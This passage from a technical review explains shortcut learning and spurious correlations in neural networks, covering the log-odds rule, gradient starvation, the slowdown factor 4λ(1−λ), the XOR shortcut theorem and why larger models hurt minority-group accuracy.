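The error rate on the minority is Φ(½ ln(λ/(1−λ)) − 1), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Above λ = 0.88, where the attribute's contribution equals the core evidence of a typical example, the predictor with the highest training accuracy does worse than chance on the minority. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, derive an expression of the same form for a linear classifier on a network's internal features. The classifier's worst-group error is Φ of half the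 difference between its reliance on a spurious direction and its reliance on a core direction.

Colour and digit in the two-colour MNIST are also independent given the label, so the same rule applies. The digit contributes ±1.10 to the log-odds, and a colour that matches the label 90% of the time contributes ±2.20. Colour decides every prediction, and the digit changes only the confidence. The odds are 27 to 1 when the two agree and 3 to 1 when they conflict. The best predictor for that training set is right on 90% of it and on 10% of the test set. With both training sets pooled, colour matches the label 85% of the time and still outweighs the digit. The best predictor on the pooled data would therefore also score 10% at test, close to the 17.1% scored by the ordinary network trained on that data.

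Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, prove the log-odds rule for text and test models trained on biased data. They fine-tuned six language models on two tasks. In the first, the models judged whether a solution to a math problem was correct, and the attribute was a user's stated opinion of the solution. In the second, the models told attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, and the attribute was the person's gender. The strength of the association between attribute and label was 0.95 in training, and the researchers reversed its direction at test. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 at chance. The models scored 0.06 to 0.08 in mathematics and 0.27 to 0.38 for occupations, depending on the type of fine-tuning.

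By that measure, a predictor that copied the attribute would score 0.05, and the best rule in the Gaussian example would score 0.32. So the models came close to pure copying in mathematics. Based on the rule, this may be because their core evidence was weaker there. Models trained on balanced data reached only 0.69 to 0.79 in mathematics, compared with about 0.94 for occupations.

Because the form is additive, a model can also rely heavily on the attribute and still retain the core features. If each attribute value shifts the log-odds by a constant, averaging a model's predictions over versions of a text with each attribute value restores the ranking that the core features alone would give. When Matton and colleagues averaged predictions this way for the models they had fine-tuned on the whole text, AUROC rose from 0.27 to 0.91 for occupations and from 0.06 to 0.70 for mathematics.

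### Training loss and loss after a shift

The chain rule also works in the other order:

I(Y;C,A) = I(Y;A) + I(Y;C|A)

A learner that uses the attribute as well as possible has a loss of H(Y|A), which is 0.29 bits at λ = 0.95 and 0.08 bits at λ = 0.99. Learning the core features can reduce the loss by at most this amount. Without the attribute, a core feature that determines the label would reduce the loss by a full bit. At λ = 0.95, three quarters of the loss comes from the 5% of examples in the minority, where the attribute-only predictor gives the correct class a probability of 0.05 and has a loss of 4.32 bits.

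A noisy core feature lowers the loss by even less for a learner that already uses the attribute. In the Gaussian example at λ = 0.95, it lowers that learner's loss by only 0.12 bits and raises its accuracy from 95% to 96%. It lowers the loss by 0.49 bits for a learner that starts from nothing.

The table compares the predictors from this example on the training data and on test data where label and attribute are independent.

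| Predictor | Training accuracy | Training loss (bits) | Test accuracy | Test loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds for every example | 50% | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| Core feature only | 84.1% | 0.51 | 84.1% | 0.51 |
| Attribute only | 95% | 0.29 | 50% | 2.20 |
| Core feature and attribute | 96.0% | 0.17 | 65.6% | 1.19 |

The two predictors with the lowest training loss have the highest test loss, and both have a higher test loss than guessing. The attribute-only predictor has a loss of 0.07 bits on half of the test examples and 4.32 bits on the other half, for an average of 2.20 bits. This average is the sum of the 1 bit of uncertainty that remains at test and the Kullback–Leibler divergence of 1.20 bits between the true probabilities (even odds) and the predicted ones (19 to 1). The predictor that uses both features is right about two times in three at test, but its loss is still higher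 than that of guessing because it makes its errors on the minority with such high confidence.

A smaller shift would raise the loss less, and the predictor that uses both features still has a lower loss than the core-only one as long as the agreement rate at test stays above about 0.80. If the test rate were known, the best predictor would use it in place of λ in the log-odds rule. At a rate of 0.5 the attribute term disappears, so the core-only rule is the best predictor when the label and attribute are independent in the test data.

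The core-only rule is also the safest choice when the test rate could be anything, because its loss is 0.51 bits on both the majority and the minority. No predictor has an average loss below 0.51 bits on test data split evenly between the two groups, so any predictor that does better than this on one group must do worse on the other. Its average loss will then be above 0.51 bits when the test data comes mostly from the other group.

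Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, obtain a similar result for error rates in a model where the spurious feature is also Gaussian. With means of ±1 for the core feature and ±2 for the spurious one, the lowest worst-group error for a single classifier is 15.9%, the same as with the core feature alone. Separate classifiers for the majority and the minority would each have an error of 1.3%, because the spurious feature points in opposite directions in the two groups and each classifier could use the direction that holds for its own. Using a single classifier for both groups therefore raises the worst-group error by at least 14.6 percentage points.

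### Why perfect dependence hides the core feature

At λ = 1 in the two-by-two model, the label, the core feature and the attribute always have the same value, so swapping the core feature and attribute columns leaves the dataset unchanged. A rule based on either column has zero loss. More data from the same source doesn't help distinguish the two rules, because every new example repeats one of the same two combinations of values.

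When the core feature is noisy and the attribute perfectly predicts the label, the best predictor copies the attribute and ignores the core feature. The term ln(λ/(1−λ)) grows without limit as λ approaches 1. At λ = 1, H(Y|A) is zero, so the core feature cannot reduce the loss any further.

Mathematical guarantees for robust predictors therefore usually assume some overlap between the groups. *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021) requires that every combination of label and attribute that would occur if the two were independent also has a positive probability in training. A finite sample from such a distribution may still contain no counterexamples. At λ = 0.9999, for example, a training set of a thousand images has a 90% chance of containing none.

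Even with plentiful counterexamples, a learner can still fail if it isn't told which feature is spurious. Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022) prove in *Nuisances via Negativa* that for any learning algorithm that sees only inputs and labels, there is a family of distributions on which it can fail. The distributions differ only in how the attribute relates to the label, and one fixed predictor is 90% accurate on all of them. But after training on one distribution, the algorithm does no better than chance on another.

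The proof uses two families that share a training distribution but require incompatible predictors. For example, suppose the input consists of two bits, and each matches the label 90% of the time, independently of the other given the label. In one possible world, the first bit keeps its 90% agreement while the second's may change, and in the other world the roles are swapped. The training data are identical in both worlds, but a predictor that copies the first bit is 90% accurate everywhere in the first world and can be wrong on every example in the second. The learner needs information beyond the examples, such as attribute labels, data from several sources with different agreement rates, or knowledge of which parts of the input define the class.

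### When using the attribute is legitimate

If the relation between attribute and label stays the same in deployment, discarding the attribute raises the expected log loss by I(Y;A|C) bits with no benefit. That assumption may be reasonable for a model retrained often on fresh data from the place where it runs. In the Gaussian example, though, using the attribute lowers the loss by 0.34 bits if the agreement rate stays at 0.95, and raises it by about twice as much, 0.67 bits, if the attribute becomes independent of the label.

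An attribute can also remain useful after its relation to the label has changed, if the model can learn the new relation. In the test set of the two-colour MNIST, colour indicates the wrong label nine times in ten, so a predictor that reversed the training relation between colour and label would be 90% accurate, while one that used only the digit would be 75% accurate. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) shows that a model can make this correction without test labels, as long as the core features and the attribute are independent given the label.

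The method uses predictions from the core features as provisional labels. If colour matches the true label at an unknown rate r, it matches the digit-based prediction, which is 75% accurate, at a rate of 0.75r + 0.25(1 − r), or 0.25 + 0.5r. If the two match on 30% of the unlabelled test images, then r is 10%, and the model can predict the opposite of what colour indicates. The paper proves that even core predictions only slightly better than chance are enough, given sufficient unlabelled data. A model that has to classify its first test image before seeing any others can't use this method.

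Some features that look spurious in a table of counts affect the label directly. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, considers short reviews such as "the pizza was amazing" in a dataset where pizza tends to get praise and sushi complaints. Both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive label, but changing the food usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, whereas changing the adjective can reverse it. Reviewers who dislike pizza are also much easier to imagine than reviewers who use "amazing" as a complaint. Eisenstein concludes that dependence between a feature and the label is necessary but not sufficient for a spurious correlation in the causal sense.

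*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) makes a finer distinction, based on whether changing a word would change the label and whether adding the word to another text would be enough to produce the label. In a negative review, changing "not" would often change the label, but adding "not" to another text often wouldn't be enough to make it negative. A model that predicts "negative" whenever "not" appears will make mistakes, and so will one that ignores the word. The log-odds rule with a constant attribute term doesn't apply here, because the effect of "not" on the label depends on the rest of the sentence.

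### Which independence a robust predictor should satisfy

Core features are independent of the attribute given the label if the label causes the core features, the attribute causes other parts of the input, and neither label nor attribute causes the other. In Waterbirds, for example, the type of bird determines what the bird looks like, and the researchers chose the background separately. Under this causal structure, a predictor that uses only core features makes predictions that are independent of the attribute within each class.

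The core-only rule's predictions are still correlated with the attribute across the training data, because the attribute is correlated with the label. In the Gaussian example, the rule predicts +1 for 81% of the training examples with attribute +1 and for 19% of those with attribute −1. A training penalty on the difference between these two rates would therefore penalize the core-only rule, even though the penalty is meant to produce that rule.

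The situation is reversed when the input causes the label, as in Veitch and colleagues' example of helpfulness votes. Suppose a review's level of detail affects its helpfulness but is unrelated to its sentiment. A predictor based on detail is then independent of sentiment overall, but not among the helpful reviews. A helpful review with little detail probably got its votes from generous book buyers, and book reviews tend to be positive. Requiring independence within each class would therefore penalise the right predictor in this case.

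Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties by fine-tuning the language model BERT on Amazon reviews. In one task, the label was whether a product had the tag "Clothing", which influences the text. The penalty for dependence within classes made the model less sensitive to swapped positive and negative adjectives, while the penalty for overall dependence made it more sensitive than a model with no penalty. In another task, the label was based on helpfulness votes, and the overall penalty gave the best accuracy when the association between sentiment and label changed. Without a penalty, accuracy fell below chance when the rate at which sentiment and label agreed shifted from 0.3 to 0.8.

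Even the matching condition doesn't always give the best worst-case predictor. Veitch and colleagues prove that it does if the association is purely spurious and the groups overlap. But the association may not be purely spurious. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which is more helpful. A predictor that has to be unaffected by sentiment must give up that information, although it would be useful in every setting.

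Another approach is to change the distribution first. Makar and colleagues define an unconfounded distribution, which keeps the inputs for each combination of label and attribute as they are but makes label and attribute independent:

P°(x,y,a) = P(x|y,a) P(y) P(a)

They prove that, under the causal structure of Waterbirds, the best predictor on this distribution uses only the core features. It is also the best of all predictors whose loss doesn't change when the attribute's relation to the label does. Since label and attribute are independent here, the core-only predictor satisfies both independence conditions, so the two penalties no longer conflict.

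The comparison of the options used chest X-rays, with pneumonia as the label and sex as the attribute. In the training data, 90% of the women and 10% of the men had pneumonia.

| Training method | AUROC with the training association | AUROC with no association |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Penalty for overall dependence, biased data | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Penalty for dependence within classes, biased data | 0.73 | 0.71 |
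| Penalty for overall dependence, data weighted to match P° | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The penalty for overall dependence made the model more stable on biased data but less accurate than weighting did. The penalty within classes is correct for this causal structure, yet it did no better. Makar and colleagues suspect this penalty is hard to estimate from small batches of images, because each batch has to be split by class.

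Making the label and attribute independent is enough only if the input keeps core features and the attribute separate. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call this distribution "nuisance-randomized" in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, and give an example in which every measured feature mixes the two. The label and attribute are numbers. One feature is the label minus the attribute, the other is the label plus the attribute, and both include noise. Both features predict the label when the attribute is independent of it, so the best predictor uses both, in proportions that suit that distribution. If the attribute rises twice as fast as the label in later data, the first feature falls as the label rises, and the predictor can do worse than one that ignores the input.

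Adding the two features solves this example because it cancels the attribute. In general, Puli and colleagues look for a representation Z for which, on the randomised distribution, the attribute adds no information about the label once Z is known (I(Y;A|Z) = 0). They prove that a predictor based on such a representation never does worse than one that ignores the input, whatever the relation between attribute and label becomes. Among these representations, the one with the most information about the label is best for every member of the family.

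## How a learned attribute slows the learning of core features

In the two-by-two model, a network trained by gradient descent can spend most of its training predicting from the attribute because of how the loss weights the examples. This can happen even with unlimited data, which contains plenty of counterexamples, and even though the best predictor does not need the attribute.

Gradient descent changes each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. With cross-entropy, the size of the change from one example is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. When the network can't yet tell two classes apart, p is 0.5, so 1 − p is also 0.5. Once the network can use the attribute to reach p = 0.95, 1 − p falls to 0.05, and the weight on the core feature in that example grows at a tenth of the original rate.

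*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. In one experiment, the researchers brightened the dog pictures and darkened the cat pictures in a training set, and the network then classified images by brightness alone. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a smaller example, in which a two-layer network with 500 hidden units classified points in a plane. When a straight line couldn't quite separate the classes, the network used both coordinates. After a slight shift of the points made the horizontal coordinate enough to separate the classes, the network ignored the vertical one.

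### Why the network learns the simpler feature first

Qiu and colleagues worked out how starvation depends on the agreement rate and on the complexity of the two features. In their strings of +1s and −1s, each feature is either a parity or a staircase. A parity is the product of all the entries in its block, and knowing all but one of them gives no information about the result. A staircase is the sign of x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + …, so the first entry alone gives some information about the result, and each longer product adds more. Training time grows exponentially with the number of entries involved, called the degree, for parities, but only polynomially for staircases.

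The theory covers parities, where the label is the product of the c core entries of a string of ±1s. A neuron whose input weights are all 1 is active when most entries are +1, so it computes a majority vote. At the start of training the network's output is zero for every string, and the gradient for the neuron's weight on entry xⱼ depends on the average of the label times xⱼ over the strings that activate the neuron. If xⱼ is a core entry, multiplying the label by xⱼ cancels that entry and leaves the product of the other c − 1. The gradient is therefore proportional to the correlation between the majority vote and this product.

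Write ξₖ for the correlation between the vote and a product of k entries. In a string of n entries it shrinks roughly as n^(−(k−1)/2), because a majority vote carries very little information about a long product. Compared with an irrelevant entry, the gradient is larger by

½ (|ξ_{c−1}| + |ξ_{c+1}|) for a core entry

½ ρ (|ξ_{s−1}| + |ξ_{s+1}|) for an attribute entry

where s is the degree of the attribute and ρ = 2λ − 1 is its correlation with the label. The attribute loses some of its gradient because it agrees with the label only part of the time, but gains because its product is shorter. In long strings, the gain grows as n^((c−s)/2).

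The table applies these formulas to strings of 21 entries with a core parity of degree 10.

| Degree of the attribute | Attribute's gradient advantage relative to the core feature's, at λ = 0.9 | Agreement rate above which the attribute has the larger advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 times | 0.52 |
| 6 | 3.3 times | 0.62 |
| 8 | 1.3 times | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.8 times | none |

A network initially learns a much simpler attribute faster than the core feature at almost any agreement rate above chance. If the attribute is nearly as complex as the core feature, this happens only when it reliably predicts the label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition of the same form for a linearised network, which learns the spurious feature faster when βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ. Here βˢ and βᶜ are the strengths of the spurious and core features, and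 α corresponds to the agreement rate.

Qiu and colleagues then show that if training adjusts the hidden layer first and the output layer afterwards, the network can learn the attribute almost perfectly while it still knows nothing of the core feature. At that point the loss is lowest when the output is the attribute's term in the log-odds rule,

ln(λ/(1−λ)) × attribute

which gives the label suggested by the attribute a probability of exactly λ.

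### The slowdown factor

Suppose the network has reached this attribute-only optimum, and the part that will later compute the core feature still outputs values close to zero. The network then gives the correct class a probability of λ on majority examples and 1 − λ on minority examples. Each example's gradient weight is one minus this probability, which is 1 − λ for majority examples and λ for minority examples.

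The core feature agrees with the label in both groups, so their contributions add up. Multiplying each group's share of the data by its gradient weight gives

core signal = λ(1−λ) + (1−λ)λ = 2λ(1−λ)

Without a spurious correlation, every example has a weight of ½ and the signal is ½. The ratio is the slowdown factor:

2λ(1−λ) / ½ = 4λ(1−λ)

The spurious attribute agrees with the label only in the majority group, so majority and minority examples push its weight in opposite directions and their effects cancel. Its weight stays constant while the core feature's weight grows slowly.

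The factor also equals 1 − ρ²:

1 − (2λ−1)² = 4λ − 4λ² = 4λ(1−λ)

In the balanced model ρ² is the chi-squared measure of dependence, so the slowdown factor follows directly from the table of label and attribute.

| Agreement rate λ | Correlation ρ | Slowdown factor | Time needed at that rate, compared with λ = 0.5 | Conditional entropy H(Y\|A) (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
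| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 0.971 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 1.6 | 0.722 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 2.8 | 0.469 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.19 | 5.3 | 0.286 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 25 | 0.081 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.004 | 250 | 0.011 |

The core signal falls faster than H(Y|A), the loss that the core feature could still remove. At λ = 0.99, 8% of the original loss remains, but only 4% of the original core signal. When dependence is nearly perfect, halving the number of minority examples roughly halves the signal.

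Squared loss produces the same slowdown as cross-entropy. Its gradient weight is the difference between label and output, and the best output from the attribute alone is ρ times the attribute. The weight is then 1 − ρ in the majority and 1 + ρ in the minority, and it averages 1 − ρ² over the data, compared with 1 at the start.

In Qiu and colleagues' proof, the remaining gradient points in the same direction as it would on balanced data but is shorter. A higher learning rate would amplify the random variation between batches along with the gradient. Half of the core signal now comes from the minority, which at λ = 0.95 is 5% of the examples. If the examples in both groups are otherwise equally variable, a batch has to be 5.3 times as large to estimate the core gradient with the same relative precision as on balanced data.

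The formula describes the moment when the attribute is fully learned and the core feature not at all. If the network's output is γ_c times the core feature plus γ_s times the attribute, then as γ_c grows later in training, even the minority examples get a reasonable probability, and the best value of γ_s falls. For a very large γ_c, the slowdown factor approaches 2√(λ(1−λ)), the square root of its initial value, which is 0.60 at λ = 0.9 and 0.20 at λ = 0.99. Qiu and colleagues also found in numerical calculations that the slowdown is milder late in training.

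### How long the core feature takes

In their main experiments, they trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden neurons using stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch at each step, here 64 strings. Each epoch used 10,000 newly drawn strings. They counted the epochs until the network's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the core feature on balanced data, which is equivalent to 97.5% accuracy. They repeated the main runs 30 times for each setting.

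The time to learn the core feature changed little with the agreement rate λ until λ reached about 0.8, and then rose sharply. For parities, learning became much slower above λ = 0.9. Even at λ = 0.99, the network eventually fitted the core feature perfectly.

Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the threshold. The attribute's initial gradient exceeds the core feature's only above a certain agreement rate, and neurons that have learned a strongly predictive attribute are hard to redirect. The slowdown factor alone would also look like a threshold on a plot, because it predicts that training takes only 1.6 times as long at λ = 0.8 but 25 times as long at 0.99. The initial gradient can't explain a threshold of 0.8 for the degree-4 attribute in the worked example above, since this attribute's initial gradient is already larger than the core feature's once λ exceeds 0.52.

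Simpler attributes delayed learning of the core feature for longer. The slowdown factor doesn't include the attribute's complexity, but a network learns a simpler attribute sooner, so its core gradient is weaker for more of training. An attribute almost as complex as the core feature still caused a substantial delay. Repeated parity runs varied widely when the attribute was both complex and strongly correlated with the label, while staircase runs were stable.

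In the staircase experiments, the network learned parts of both features at the same time, so there was no clear moment when it finished learning the attribute and started learning the core feature. The derivation of the slowdown factor assumes such a moment. The factor is most accurate when the attribute is far simpler than the core feature, as in the parity experiments with degrees 4 and 10.

When training data are limited, a slower start on the core feature can leave the network permanently worse at learning it. Qiu and colleagues trained a network on 60,000 strings, using a staircase of degree 10 for the attribute and one of degree 14 for the core feature. The final correlation with the core feature was 0.56 at λ = 0.9, compared with 0.76 when the attribute was independent of the label. They found a similar loss with images that pair a cat or dog (the core feature) with a truck or car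 (the attribute), where the correlation was 0.375 at λ = 0.95 and 0.70 without the association.

In images that paired a truck or car with a handwritten digit or an item of clothing, networks that had already learned general visual features from another dataset were much less sensitive to λ and to the complexity of the attribute than networks with random initial weights. On Waterbirds, networks with random initial weights failed to learn the type of bird at all. A pretrained network can already extract much of the core feature when training begins, so it doesn't satisfy the assumption that the core output starts near zero.

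### Separate neurons and a persistent attribute

In the string experiments, each neuron's weights show which entries it uses. Qiu and colleagues found that almost all the neurons that picked up the attribute early kept using it. The core feature developed in other neurons, whose weights on the attribute's entries had not jumped early. Four-layer networks showed a similar division.

Their theory explains this division. If a neuron's weight on every attribute entry is larger than all its core weights combined, the attribute entries alone determine whether the neuron is active. The paper assumes that the core part of the network responds equally strongly to every string. Under this assumption, the gradient on such a neuron's core weights averages to zero over all strings, so gradient descent can't move the neuron towards the core feature. A small network may have too few neurons left to learn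 the core feature.

The evidence for separate neurons is weaker in images, where individual weights are harder to interpret. Qiu and colleagues kept the trained network fixed and fitted a new final layer twice, once to predict the core feature and once to predict the attribute. On Waterbirds, 135 neurons had large weights for the type of bird and 72 for the background. Six neurons were in both sets, about as many as expected if sets of those sizes were drawn at random from the 1,622 neurons in use before refitting. On CelebA, the sets had 149 and 134 neurons and shared 12, while chance would give about 14. Different neurons can therefore supply the two features, but these counts don't show that training separates the features more than chance would.

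When λ was high, the network also kept the attribute after learning the core feature. With parities of degrees 4 and 10, a new final layer could still recover the attribute after long training, even with a penalty on large weights. When λ was about 0.6, the network gradually lost the attribute as it learned the core feature.

The loss function accounts for some of this persistence. At λ = 0.9, the best value of γ_s is 2.20 when the network knows nothing of the core feature. Qiu and colleagues describe it as falling to zero when γ_c becomes infinite, but minimising their loss at each finite γ_c gives a different limit:

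γ_s → ½ ln(λ/(1−λ))

At λ = 0.9, the attribute's weight therefore never falls below 1.10, half its original value. The network classifies the minority correctly once γ_c exceeds about 1.42, but it remains less confident on the minority than on the majority. If a new image shows the core feature only faintly, the attribute can still determine the prediction.

### A proof for XOR with a linear shortcut

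Qiu and colleagues' theory describes separate moments of training under simplifying assumptions, such as training one layer at a time. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) mathematically analyzed a whole training run, from random initial weights to test accuracy, with both layers trained together.

The input is a string of d entries, each +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two, +1 if they differ and −1 if they are equal. The third entry is the attribute, which equals the label with probability λ, and the other d − 3 entries are random. The network can read the attribute from a single entry, but it has to combine the first two entries to compute the label, because neither alone predicts it. The network has two layers and is trained with cross-entropy loss on fresh batches.

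Their proof tracks two parts of each neuron's input weights: the shortcut weight, on the third entry, and the signal weight, in the direction needed for XOR. At initialization, the shortcut weight and the output weight have opposite signs in some neurons, so these neurons push the prediction away from the label that usually goes with the attribute. A very short first phase of training, lasting roughly √(log d / d)/η steps, where η is the learning rate, makes the signs agree in every neuron.

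The shortcut weight then grows exponentially for about (log log d)/η steps. The signal weight can also grow exponentially during this phase, and nothing suppresses it yet. But the data contribute a constant term to the shortcut weight's update at every step, while the corresponding term for the signal weight is smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of this phase, the network bases its predictions on the attribute for almost every input.

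Most of training takes place in the last phase, where the growth of the shortcut weight w follows approximately

change in w per step ≈ η w (λ − q)

where q is the probability the network gives to the label suggested by the attribute. Growth slows as q approaches λ, the attribute-only optimum found by Qiu and colleagues. As the network becomes confident on the majority, the gradient on the signal weight shrinks exponentially with the size of the margin, the network's output in favour of the correct label. The signal weight therefore grows very little for the rest of the run.

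The theorem states that at the end of the run, with high probability,

majority accuracy ≥ 1 − d^(−C) and minority accuracy ≤ d^(−C)

for some large constant C. As d grows, the first accuracy tends to 1 and the second to 0. Without the shortcut, a network of this type learns XOR from about d examples times a power of log d, as Margalit Glasgow had proved earlier. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network sees about that many examples and still fails. In another version of the theorem, with much smaller initial weights, it sees far more examples and fails as well.

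The proof's analysis of the last phase requires the minority share, 1 − λ, to shrink faster than 1/log d as the strings get longer. By the end of the run, the network's confidence in the attribute, q, has risen to about 1 − 1/log d. If the minority share were larger than 1/log d, q would have passed λ, and the shortcut weight would have started to shrink before the run ended. The analysis of the two earlier phases also holds for a constant minority share.

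Counterexamples can be plentiful even as their share shrinks. The theorem assumes batches much larger than d(log d)⁶, so a minority share of 1/(log d)² would still leave more than d(log d)⁴ counterexamples in every batch. The network fails because its gradient gives them too little total weight during the available time. The theorem doesn't cover much longer training, so it is compatible with Qiu and colleagues' finding that the core feature eventually appears at λ = 0.99.

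### When the minority share stays constant

For a constant minority share, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and a simplified calculation, not a full proof. In the simulations, they trained a network of ten neurons on strings of 100 entries. When the minority share was large enough, the shortcut weights first grew and then shrank, and several neurons learned the XOR signal at around step 500. Neurons with large signal weights had small shortcut weights, and vice versa. The network retained the shortcut but could eventually classify both groups correctly.

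The calculation considers one neuron that uses both features. Its shortcut weight settles at √ln(λ/(1−λ)). From there, a small signal weight grows exponentially at the rate

R = 2λ(1−λ) ln(λ/(1−λ))

and overtakes the shortcut weight after a time of

ln(shortcut weight / initial signal weight) / R

The term 2λ(1−λ) is the core signal from the slowdown factor, and it also starts at ½ here. The rate includes a logarithm because the neuron's output weight grows together with its shortcut weight, and a larger output weight speeds up the learning of both features.

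With an initial signal weight of 0.001, the crossing takes 18 units of time at λ = 0.9, 27 at 0.95 and 84 at 0.99. Raising λ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the time by 4.6, whereas the slowdown factor alone would multiply it by 9.

The milder increase may not carry over to whole networks. In the simulations, the signal grew in neurons with little shortcut weight, and the larger output weight would not help those neurons. The formula is also misleading for weak correlations. As λ approaches 0.5, R falls to zero, although a network easily learns XOR when the shortcut is absent. LaBonte and Muthukumar do not fully analyze networks with many neurons, and their results cover only two-layer networks, ±1 data and one feature of each kind.

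### Does noise from small batches favour core features?

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) are more optimistic in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*. They argue that the randomness of small batches favours the core feature, whereas training on the full dataset at every step favours the shortcut.

In one game-theoretic model, each training example is a player with two strategies. Its gradient can mainly train either the neurons for the core feature or those for the shortcut. The payoff is the fall in the example's loss, which depends on which neurons the update as a whole is training. The strategy with the higher payoff gains players in the next round, and a few players switch at random.

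The payoffs depend on how far each group of neurons has been trained and how much the strategies interfere. The table shows the payoffs, calculated with the paper's formulas, for a network that has learned much of the shortcut (training intensity 0.4) and almost none of the core feature (0.02), with an interference of 0.5.

| Strategy of the example | Payoff if the update trains core neurons | Payoff if the update trains shortcut neurons |
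|---|---|---|
| Core | 1.18 | −0.59 |
| Shortcut | 0.30 | 0.59 |

Each example gets a payoff of 1.18 if all examples use the core strategy, and 0.59 if all use the shortcut. But against an even mixture of the two, the shortcut strategy has an average payoff of 0.44 and the core strategy only 0.30. The core strategy has the higher payoff only when core examples supply over 57% of the update.

With full-batch training, every example is trained in the same mixture. Li and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions and if random switches between strategies are very rare, the population then spends almost all its time in the state where every example uses the shortcut. If the examples are split into random batches, some batches may by chance contain enough core examples for the core strategy to do better than the shortcut. For a large enough dataset, the favoured long-run state is then the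 one where every example uses the core strategy.

One experiment used a two-colour version of MNIST in which the digit always determines the label and colour agrees with the label 90% of the time. Colour accounted for 25% of the variation in the pixels and digit class for 17%, which helps explain why networks pick up colour first. The examples' gradients still clustered by colour after full-batch training, but they clustered by digit class after training with batches of 128. Test accuracy was also higher with the small batches (98.06%) than with the full batch (97.10%).

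The accuracy figures are weak evidence about the shortcut because colour and label had the same association in the test data as in the training data. A network that used only colour would score 90%, so both networks must have learned a good deal about the digits. Even if all the errors were on minority examples, accuracy on those examples would be 71% for the full batch and 81% for small batches. Smaller batches also mean more updates per pass through the data, which could contribute to the difference.

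The result is compatible with the XOR theorem because the two analyze training in batches under different assumptions. LaBonte and Muthukumar start from random weights and study what the network learns in a limited number of steps, with a minority share that approaches zero. Li and colleagues assume that separate core and shortcut neurons already exist, use squared loss, reuse a finite dataset and study training as time goes to infinity. They also call their match between game rounds and real batches approximate. The XOR theorem uses batches so large that random variation between them hardly matters, so it doesn't show whether noise from small batches would help.

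The two results suggest that once some neurons have begun to learn the core feature, batch noise might help the network move to it from the shortcut. The XOR theorem shows that training in batches is not enough by itself. A direct test would compare small and large batches on the XOR task with the same minority share and number of updates. LaBonte and Muthukumar used batches of 5,000 in all their simulations.

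Li and colleagues also note that a network that has learned too much of the shortcut early on may be very hard to correct. In their model, random noise in the images makes this worse, because the network can lower its loss by memorising the noise in individual examples, which leaves less pressure to learn the core feature.

The optimiser and its step size also affect how much a network relies on the attribute. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) used Qiu and colleagues' staircase data to compare SGD with Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Networks trained with Adam had higher test accuracy, learned more of the core feature and retained less of the attribute than networks trained with SGD, which relied heavily on it. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* reports that larger steps also make networks more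 robust. The slowdown factor gives the size of the core gradient once the attribute has been learned, but the optimiser affects how quickly the weights change in response to that gradient.

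## Few counterexamples, large models and memorisation

The results on slow learning mostly assumed a steady supply of new examples. In practice, training goes through one fixed set many times, and only about (1 − λ)n of its n examples contradict the attribute. Waterbirds has 240 such images, including the 56 in its smallest group, waterbirds on land. A large network can memorise so few images individually from their incidental details, without learning what waterbirds have in common.

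Memorisation shows up as a gap between training and test accuracy on the minority groups. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that networks trained in the ordinary way on several biased datasets often classified every minority training example correctly but did poorly on the same groups in validation and test data. The gap was especially large when the attribute was simple, such as the brightness of the background.

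### Larger models, worse minority accuracy

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020), Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues varied model size. For CelebA, they trained ResNet-10 networks of increasing width. For Waterbirds, they ran each image through a fixed pretrained network, computed between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of its output, and fitted a logistic regression to them. They trained all the models to minimise a reweighted loss, which divides each example's loss by its group's share of the data so that every group counts equally.

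| Dataset | Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Narrowest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA | Wide enough to fit all training examples | 0% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | Enough random features to fit all training examples | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error fell as the models grew, so anyone choosing a model by that measure would have picked a large one. Without reweighting, worst-group error was high at every size.

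To find out which properties of the data cause this, the researchers generated 3,000 synthetic examples. Each has 100 core numbers, scattered around the label (+1 or −1) with variance σ²_core, and 100 spurious numbers, scattered around the attribute with variance σ²_spu. They varied the majority fraction (the agreement rate λ) and the ratio σ²_core/σ²_spu. The ratio is high when the spurious numbers indicate the attribute more clearly than the core numbers indicate the label. In the main runs λ was 0.9 and the ratio was 100.

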